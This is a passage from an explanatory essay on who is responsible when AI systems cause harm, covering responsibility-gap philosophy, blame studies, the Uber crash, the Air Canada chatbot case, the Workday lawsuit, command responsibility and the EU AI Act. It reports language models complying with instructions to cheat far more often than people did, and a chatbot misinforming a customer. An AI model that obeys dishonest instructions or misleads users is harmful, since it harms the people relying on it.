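Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap at all. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a choice between two possibilities. If someone can trace responsibility to a person, there is no gap. If nobody can, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then the demand for a responsible party is unfounded, so there is still no gap. (Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines.)

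On this view, the man's death is a misfortune, like a death in a landslide. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap gives a reason to treat it differently, because a person who made the same decision would have been responsible. However, he admits that his definition also covers animals. A wolf that kills a hiker would create a gap, and few people think this is a problem for morality. Sparrow offers a better reason, which is that respect for the dead requires someone to take responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that is and why it happened. This argues strongly for having someone who must answer for the death, though less strongly for having someone to blame.

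Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think society can live with them. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. They argue that society can tolerate the gaps in AI too, provided that its makers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for AI.

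Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where two moral obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People who make such choices often feel guilty whatever they do, and others may punish them unfairly. Passing the choice to another person only moves the distress, whereas a machine can make it without suffering. Danaher argues that this helps only if people accept that no one has to bear responsibility afterwards. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

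Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the result, so managers who let software divide a hospital's budget would be as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher has two main answers. The first is that delegating puts some distance between the managers and the result, as when two farmers let an arbitrator divide a field. The second is that in a tragic choice, nobody should have been blamed in the first place.

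The second answer is better, but it makes the machine less important. If managers deserve no blame for a tragic choice, they can make it themselves, and the machine only spares them distress. That distress may be useful, since a manager who hates choosing between patients has a reason to ask for another bed. Danaher also recognises that people could call a choice tragic to escape responsibility for it, and wants organisations to discuss openly whether it really is tragic before they delegate it. The man with pneumonia was not the victim of a tragic choice, because nobody else needed the bed.

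### Many hands

A responsibility gap is easily confused with the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described in 1980 and Helen Nissenbaum later applied to computing. In that problem, many people each contribute a little to a harm, and it is hard to say who is responsible. Suppose an engineer left an unusual blood test out of the hospital's trial, a manager cut the staff's training short and a nurse entered the man's age wrongly. No single lapse would have killed him, but each of them did something wrong, so an investigator who knew all the facts would divide some responsibility among them. In the original case, the investigator would not find a mistake by anyone.

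The strike on the school in Minab looks more like a case of many hands than a responsibility gap, because several people had a chance to correct the outdated record. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that AI systems can log the information they considered and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people can remember them. Such logs would make it easier to identify the people who contributed to a mistake, whether they are engineers, managers or nurses, but they cannot show that someone was at fault if nobody was.

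The two problems can also occur together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies could leave nobody to blame long before machine learning. AI adds more contributors, and each has a better excuse because the system is opaque.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which the table applies to the hospital.

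| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The board, the vendor and the doctors all took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The doctor cannot tell the family why the system refused the bed |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a forum with the power to question and judge it | An inquiry asks how the system ranks patients, and the vendor will not disclose it |
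| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The engineers think safety is the doctors' job, and the doctors lack the training to question the system |

The first three concern past events, while active responsibility concerns the future. Public accountability suffers when software moves discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. A gap in active responsibility can exist even when people know their duty. For example, soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or the confidence to resist pressure from their superiors.

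Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open. If the hospital replaced its system with a simple points score, the doctor could explain every refusal, but there might still be nobody to blame for a bad one. If the board had bought the system recklessly, the family could blame the board but might still not learn why the man was refused a bed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that better explanations or new laws alone can solve the whole problem. They favour designing organisations as well as software for meaningful human control.

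They also warn that people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful. This is a fair objection to anyone who isn't worried about gaps in blame. But an organisation can give people other reasons to be careful, for instance by making a named manager explain every serious error to the board.

### Whether the hospital itself is responsible

The argument for a responsibility gap rules out individual people and the AI system but leaves out the organisation. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations can be responsible in their own right. Such a group must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge its options, and control which one it takes. A hospital with a board, records and procedures could meet these conditions, unlike a crowd at a bus stop.

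List and Pettit also show that a group's judgement can differ from the judgements of its members. Suppose a committee of three will adopt the bed system only if it is accurate and staff can easily override it.

| Member | Is it accurate? | Can staff easily override it? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

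If the committee votes on the two questions and acts on the answers, it adopts a system that two of its three members think it should reject. B and C can each say that they opposed the system, but the committee cannot say this because its procedure produced the decision.

Not every collection of people is a group in this sense. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues against holding an AI system's developers responsible as a group, because they share only their involvement with the system and keep joining, leaving and changing roles. This is a good objection for a loose network of suppliers and freelancers, but it works less well for a hospital, which keeps its duties to patients when its staff change.

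In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares organisations with AI systems, since both can pursue goals without being human, and asks whether AI systems could also bear responsibility. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is designed to be moral or someone has agreed to take on the liability. The comment objects that moral AI is too much to demand at present and that a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It also argues that liability agreements can fill a responsibility gap only if there are separate grounds for holding a group responsible.

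Even when treated as a responsible group, the hospital is as blameless as its board if it took every reasonable precaution, although it still owes the family an explanation and the law may make it pay without fault. Treating it as a group matters most when different staff each know part of a problem. Suppose nurses had noticed that the system underrated patients on a certain drug, and engineers knew that it was about to give that drug more weight. Neither group could have predicted the man's death, but the hospital could have if it had combined what they knew.

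### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact in the original case and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed fact | Who is responsible | What happens to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor had warned the board that the system misjudged patients like this man | The board, if it added no safeguards | Premise 2 fails, because the board could have foreseen and prevented the harm |
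| A doctor had seen the blood results and could have overridden the system | The doctor, or her managers if they punished overrides | Premise 2 fails, because someone had control at the time |
| The medical director had promised to answer for the system's decisions | The director must answer, without being to blame | Premise 1 fails for answerability, which she accepted without having control |
| A human bed manager had made the decision | The bed manager | Premise 3 no longer applies, because whoever decided can be responsible |
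| Another patient had needed the last bed just as much | Nobody is to blame for the choice, but both families are owed an explanation | Premise 4 fails for blame |
| Nurses and engineers had each known half of the problem | The hospital | The premises may all be true, but the conclusion does not follow because they leave out the organisation |

A pure gap in blame therefore arises only in unusual cases, when the people involved were careful, they could not have prevented the harm, and the decision was bad enough that a person would have been at fault for making it. The last two conditions are hard to meet together. If a doctor with the blood results would have seen the mistake, the hospital could perhaps have sent those results to a doctor before the system refused the bed.

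Matthias would answer that such checks are often impossible because a machine is too fast or has too much information for anyone to supervise it. That may be true of a system that controls sixteen lifts. But decisions to refuse a patient intensive care are far less frequent, and a hospital that lets software make them without showing anyone the evidence should have to explain why a doctor could not have spent five minutes on each.

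## How people assign blame when AI and people err together

The man who died because the hospital's AI system refused him an intensive-care bed spent his last hours on an ordinary ward. His family may well blame the doctor who looked after him there, even though that doctor had never seen the blood results. People often assign blame before anyone has investigated, and the person they blame can lose their job or face a criminal charge whether or not they deserve it.

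### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over it, and go on thinking the technology is sound. The operator can protect the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident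 mainly to "human error".

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so high that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had begun to replace sensors of this type and had not yet done so on this aircraft.

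Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

People do not always blame the human operator when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it. Elish therefore expects operators to become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system's failure, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. She chose her cases to illustrate this idea and did not measure how the public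 divided the blame, so her cases cannot show how common the pattern is.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking, and Uber's own system relied on the operator to prevent a crash. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

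Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, and that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

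Blame is harsh if an operator did fail but is blamed more than the failure deserves. It is misplaced if the operator could not reasonably have done better, or takes blame that belongs to someone with more control. One test is to put other trained people in the same position, with the same displays and hours, and count how many make the same mistake. If nine in ten do, the fault lies mostly in the job and whoever designed it should answer for it, but the operator has little excuse if only one in ten does.

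The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had done too little about that risk. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, notes that the car had routinely completed the same route 72 times, and considers a loss of vigilance inevitable. That goes too far, because Vasquez was looking at a phone, not just losing focus. Her car had a camera facing her. If Uber's other test cars did too, their recordings could show how many operators looked away for as long as she did.

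Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that the NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, although the board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of the company's decisions. The board does not assign legal fault, but a reader who sees only the first line of its finding could easily think it does.

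### More responsibility for the person beside the AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,801 participants, that tested whether people blame a human more when the other party is a machine rather than a person. Participants read that a team of two at a bank had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. One member was always a human employee, and the other was either an AI system or a second person. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale where 100 meant that the employee was entirely responsible.

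When participants judged somebody else, they gave the employee an average blame score of 64 or 65 if the employee worked with an AI system and 51 to 55 if the employee worked with a colleague. When they imagined being the employee, they gave themselves 48 to 59 with AI and 41 to 48 with a colleague. People usually try to shift blame away from themselves, but they did so less when they could only shift it to an AI system. The effect was about as strong for a filing error as for falsified client records.

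Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold an employee more responsible when the employee works with AI than with a colleague because they see AI as less free to choose. In the second study, participants also rated each team member's autonomy, and they rated the employee as considerably freer beside AI than beside a colleague. This difference accounted statistically for 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's responsibility rose. Participants also thought AI had less of a mind, but neither this nor feeling that AI threatened their own worth explained the result.

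The evidence that perceived autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers measured perceived autonomy after participants had assigned responsibility, so some may have described the employee as free to justify blaming her. A better test would be to tell half the participants that the bank had forbidden her to overrule the AI. The studies were also not preregistered, and all used imaginary bank loans.

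It is doubtful that the blame should be split evenly, although Nyilasy and colleagues regard that as the correct answer because nobody knew who had erred. If software cannot be responsible, it should arguably get none of the blame, and whoever chose it should get a good deal. But the scale did not include the bank's managers or the vendor, so the employee was the only person available to blame.

### Why some managers blame the AI instead

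Wiles and colleagues found that managers at firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts took less accountability for a document attributed to an "AI employee" than for one attributed to an AI tool.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared AI with a person, not with a tool. Wiles and colleagues' estimates also allow a rough comparison between AI and a person. At firms without AI on the chart, managers took about 7 points more accountability for an AI employee's work than for a human employee's, as the bank studies would predict. At firms with AI on the chart, they took about 15 points less, but this figure is very uncertain because the group is small.

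Something about those firms, or about the task, may reverse the effect. The managers were insiders who had checked the documents themselves, whereas the bank participants only imagined a job. The effect in the bank studies changed little when participants imagined themselves in the job instead of a stranger, but imagining a job is not the same as doing it. The label may also matter, because an agent with a name and six months on the team may seem freer to choose than "an AI system", and so easier to blame. The bank participants also heard that an audit had found a harmful mistake, while the managers were doing a routine review and nobody had told them of any harm.

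One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit managers from both kinds of firm and have half of them review a loan file while the rest read about someone else reviewing it. They would randomly describe the drafter as an AI tool, an AI employee or a person, and afterwards tell half the managers that an audit had found harm. Everyone would then divide 100 points among the same candidates, including the firm's leaders and the vendor. If the label is the cause, the reviewer's share should fall when only the label changes from AI tool to AI employee. If routine is the cause, that share should rise when managers are told of harm. If being an insider is the cause, managers who reviewed the file should answer differently from those who read about it. With 150 managers for each of the 12 combinations, the experiment would need 1,800. Showing that the chart itself matters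 would also require a firm willing to list its agents on it only in randomly chosen departments.

### Mock juries

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor who had treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with new samples, including German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

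| What the doctor did | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected standard advice | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020, among doctors who gave the same dose, those who had the AI's support were rated 1.2 points higher, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised a doctor's rating by only 0.7 points. A doctor who kept to normal practice against the AI's advice was therefore rated no higher than one who followed its advice to give an unusual treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern lasted, but among American adults the AI's support added only 0.4 points in 2023, a third as much as in 2020. Attitudes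 may have changed, or the samples may have differed.

People seem to blame radiologists more for missing something that AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case of a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when AI had found it.

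It may be reasonable to blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed when the AI had warned her, since she has less excuse. But that depends on how many of the warnings are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with a tenth of the other 980. Only 18 of its 116 flags are then correct, so a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right. Jurors see only the case in which she was wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often its negative results were wrong reduced participants' support for the patient from a half to a third.

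Blame also depends on whether a doctor reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. In a later study, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty if he had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. The extra reading reduced blame even though it didn't help him find the bleed.

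The participants in all these studies read short written cases alone. Real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another, which could make the effects larger or smaller.

### Goals that leave the cheating to the machine

People who hand a task to AI may also avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them.

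In experiments where people reported die rolls, about 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. When a program did the reporting, about 75% were honest if they had to tell it which number to report for each roll, and about 50% if they chose examples to train it on. Others turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues explain that people who set a goal can profit from cheating without saying how to cheat, and so keep a better opinion of themselves.

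The 15% figure probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because any of the dial's five middle settings counted as partial cheating. The stakes were also small, since no one could earn more than 60 cents. Machines themselves were not the main cause of the cheating. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people. In a version about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to cheat only slightly more than they asked people.

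The larger difference was that the language models obeyed more often than people did. People told to cheat fully did so in only about 25 to 40% of cases, although they lost money by refusing. Four language models, all now old, complied in roughly 60 to 95% of cases. An employee who refuses an improper order protects others from it, and a firm that replaces her with software may lose that protection.

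The radiology manager who tells his booking agent to keep the waiting list short is in a similar position to the people with the dial in Köbis and colleagues' study. He never asks the agent to refuse an urgent patient, and if it does, the receptionist gets the complaint. Köbis and colleagues did not study whom outsiders blame, but the bank studies suggest that people would blame the receptionist more than if she had been working with a human colleague instead of the agent.

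### When it is safer to accept and when to override

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the situation in which workers remain accountable for results after some or all of the authority has moved to an AI system. These workers have reason to ask which choice is safer for them as well as which is right.

| Situation | Safer choice for the employee | Reason |
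|---|---|---|
| AI flags a possible disease | Accept and order another test | A missed disease brings far more blame than a false alarm |
| AI finds nothing, but she has doubts | Override and order a test | An extra test seldom brings blame, though the AI's mistake would give her some cover |
| AI recommends the usual treatment | Accept | Both normal practice and the AI support her |
| AI recommends an unusual treatment | Neither is clearly safer | Normal practice and the AI point in different directions |
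| Her employer questions overrides but not approvals | Accept | An override costs her something now, and a bad approval may never come to light |
| Her employer also plants errors and checks approvals | Override when the evidence supports it | A careless approval is likely to come to light |

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests.

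An employer can estimate such incentives in hours. Suppose a receptionist thinks there is a 30% chance that a refusal is wrong. Overriding it means half an hour of explanation. If she approves a wrongful refusal, there is a one in ten chance that someone will find out and she will spend ten hours in interviews. Approving therefore takes 18 minutes of her time on average, so she has a reason to approve despite serious doubts. If the hospital cut the explanation to ten minutes, or found a third of wrongful refusals instead of a tenth, overriding would take her less time than approving.

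## Who must answer: accountability and liability

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which must explain its conduct and may face consequences, and a forum, which can question and judge it. A forum can be a boss, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The receptionist who approves a wrongful refusal risks ten hours of interviews because her employer can make her explain herself, while the manager who chose the booking agent's settings may never be interviewed.

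On this definition, publishing the agent's log would not be enough to make the hospital accountable, since nobody in particular would have to examine it. Consulting patients before buying the agent would not be enough either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. The consequences only have to be possible, and they can include liability or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Liability and accountability can also exist separately, as when a company pays compensation without explaining anything, or a general explains a failed operation to a committee of legislators without paying anybody.

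An AI system can produce an explanation, but it cannot take the actor's place because it has nothing to lose. It can still make it harder for one person to hold another to account.

| Setting | Main forums | Element most at risk | How AI weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Boards, regulators, and courts that hear customers and job applicants | Whose conduct it was | A firm treats an output as the software's, or the vendor and its customer each attribute it to the other |
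| Health services | Appeal bodies, licensing boards, courts | Explanation | A clinician cannot say why the system flagged or refused a patient |
| Armed forces | Higher commanders, military courts, legislatures | Judgement | The law asks what a person knew, but many people and systems each held part of the information |
| Families | Relatives, and courts in serious cases | Questions | The person affected may not know that anyone made a decision |

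Tyler's wife, for example, thought the voice assistant had broken, so she had no reason to ask her husband why he had disabled it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

When his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which found in his favour in February 2024 and awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

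He claimed negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq, the tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that he lost money by relying on it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions" (quoted by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, 2024). It rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers could expect the airline to answer for everything there. The airline never explained its argument. Companies normally answer for what their staff tell customers, so the argument would have been weak even if a person had given Moffatt the advice.

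The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. If a firm had tested its chatbot thoroughly and it gave one wrong answer in 50,000, the firm could argue that it was not negligent, and the customer might need another ground for the claim. The decision does not bind other courts.

### Whether a vendor can be an employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment platform, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. American discrimination laws cover both employers and their "agents", the legal term for people or companies that act on another's behalf and under its control.

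In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was the employers' agent, the law firm Seyfarth reports. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Lin's reasoning rested mainly on Mobley's allegation that the software took part in deciding, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. By this standard, a program that removes everyone without a driving licence on the employer's instructions would be a mere tool.

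Employers' control over Workday is in question because they cannot inspect the rules its software uses to score people. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, which an employer can have without using it. This right resembles Aghion and Tirole's formal authority. Employers can reconfigure or disable features, audit results, override a rejection or end the contract. The reply is persuasive about overriding and reconfiguring, but any customer can end a contract, so that power alone should not make a supplier an agent.

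Workday said that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. This statement supports Workday's claim that it rejected nobody, but it also helps Mobley show that employers had the control that agency requires. Much will depend on who held real authority, which means how far the software's scores determined whom employers rejected.

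No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants can bring that claim. In September, applicants asked to sue on behalf of much larger classes that could include millions of people. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports their argument that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court could settle the main question once for everyone.

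Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently and that there is no evidence the disputed features were used on most of the 15,000. Workday also notes that plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because nearly every employer rejects or ignores most applicants. Rejection rates by age at the two kinds of employer would be much more informative. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

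If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue separately, but few would be able to pay for the statistical work, and many may not know they have a possible claim. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* think there have been few such lawsuits partly because applicants don't know that employers use AI. Chang adds that a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That leaves a private lawsuit as the main option for many applicants.

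### Directors' duty to supervise

A firm's directors answer to the company and its shareholders. They can delegate most tasks, but not the duty to supervise how others carry them out. An English court applied this rule to directors of Barings, the bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses. In 2011, an Australian court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on managers and auditors, but the court held that each director had to read the accounts and understand them well enough to notice such an error.

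A board can let software set prices, but it needs a way to find out when the prices go wrong, and it cannot approve the annual accounts based on an AI summary. This duty of oversight is demanding but often hard to enforce in court. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders who complain of poor oversight generally have to prove bad faith, for example that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system. A board that received a monthly slide about AI and never discussed it might well escape liability.

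### Refusals by clinicians and advice from software

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to process requests for care and approve them without human review, but forbids the software to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question may make those decisions, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances.

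California's law requires someone who could lose their professional licence to answer for each refusal, but it does not ensure that this person had time to consider the case. In the dispute over nH Predict, UnitedHealth's subsidiary already says that physicians make the decisions, so requiring a physician's signature would do little to resolve it. The law also generally does not apply to private Medicare plans, which come under federal rules.

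Doctors' liability for malpractice depends on whether they met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. AI advice does not set that standard, so a doctor who gives the usual dose is fairly safe from liability, even if the software recommended five times as much and the patient died but would have survived on the higher dose. If she gives the higher dose and it harms the patient, she cannot rely on the software's recommendation alone as her defense. She needs experts to testify that competent doctors would have relied on the software too. In England, the support of a responsible body of medical opinion is enough if that opinion stands up to logical analysis.

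Malpractice law gives AI's support less weight than the mock jurors of 2020 did. It encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which protects patients from bad advice but also leads doctors to ignore some good advice. The standard can change as more doctors use AI. Once most radiologists compare their readings with a program's, a radiologist who does not may be negligent, and one who rejects the program's warning will need a reason that other radiologists accept. The hospital may also be liable for its employee's negligence, or for its own carelessness in choosing, testing or maintaining the software.

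### What a commander should have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes his subordinates committed. The doctrine applies only if he had effective control over them, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish what they did. It also requires that he knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or were about to, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, punish those responsible, or report them to someone who could.

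Under the doctrine of command responsibility, software cannot be the subordinate, because it has no intent and so cannot commit a crime. The doctrine covers the use of AI only through the people who operate it. Suppose a commander knows from trials that 2% of the targets a system marks are wrong. If his force attacks 1,000 of them without further checks, he should expect about 20 mistakes. Knowing this does not by itself prove he knew that his subordinates would commit crimes, because an honest mistake after every feasible check is not a crime.

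The commander can judge from the error rate how much checking is needed. If he also has records of operators approving each target within seconds, he should know that they are attacking without proper verification. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the operators' conduct was criminal, which is difficult if they believed the targets were military, as the debate over Minab showed. The case is much stronger if operators told him that the system was marking civilians and he ordered them to continue. He could then be guilty of the attacks himself, even without this doctrine.

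A commander might prefer not to learn the system's error rate. The Rome Statute's phrase "should have known" suggests that he has a duty to find out. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test, which required that a superior already have information that put him on notice. Failing to look for it was not enough. Under that test, a commander who never had the system tested could be less likely to be held liable than one who had it tested and ignored the result. The Rome Statute's rule suits AI better because an army can measure error rates before a war and keep measuring them as conditions change.

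A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the laws of war, and may owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty.

### European duties and their dates

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on vendors and deployers of "high-risk" systems. Such systems include software that sorts job applications and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Vendors must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override them and stop them. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

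The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of an AI system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell workers before using it at the workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

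A hospital that kept its logs for only six months could lose the evidence before a patient learned that an earlier scan would have found his cancer. The Act requires hospitals to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which in this case should be much longer.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them.

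| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities that were already in use |

Other systems already in use when the duties begin will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private firm could therefore buy a recruitment system in 2027 and use it for years without the duties applying to it, which gives firms a reason to buy early and put off improvements.

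Having a person approve a decision may not exempt an AI system from the duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a system can count as high-risk because of its actual influence on employment decisions, even if a person formally makes them.

The AI Act relies mostly on regulators and fines, which do not compensate people who are harmed. A new EU product liability directive covers compensation and treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it does not. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult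 to prove.

The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley. It mainly makes manufacturers and importers liable, and applies to a hospital that uses their software only if the hospital substantially modifies that software. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law still governs most claims against deployers.

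### Who answers at home

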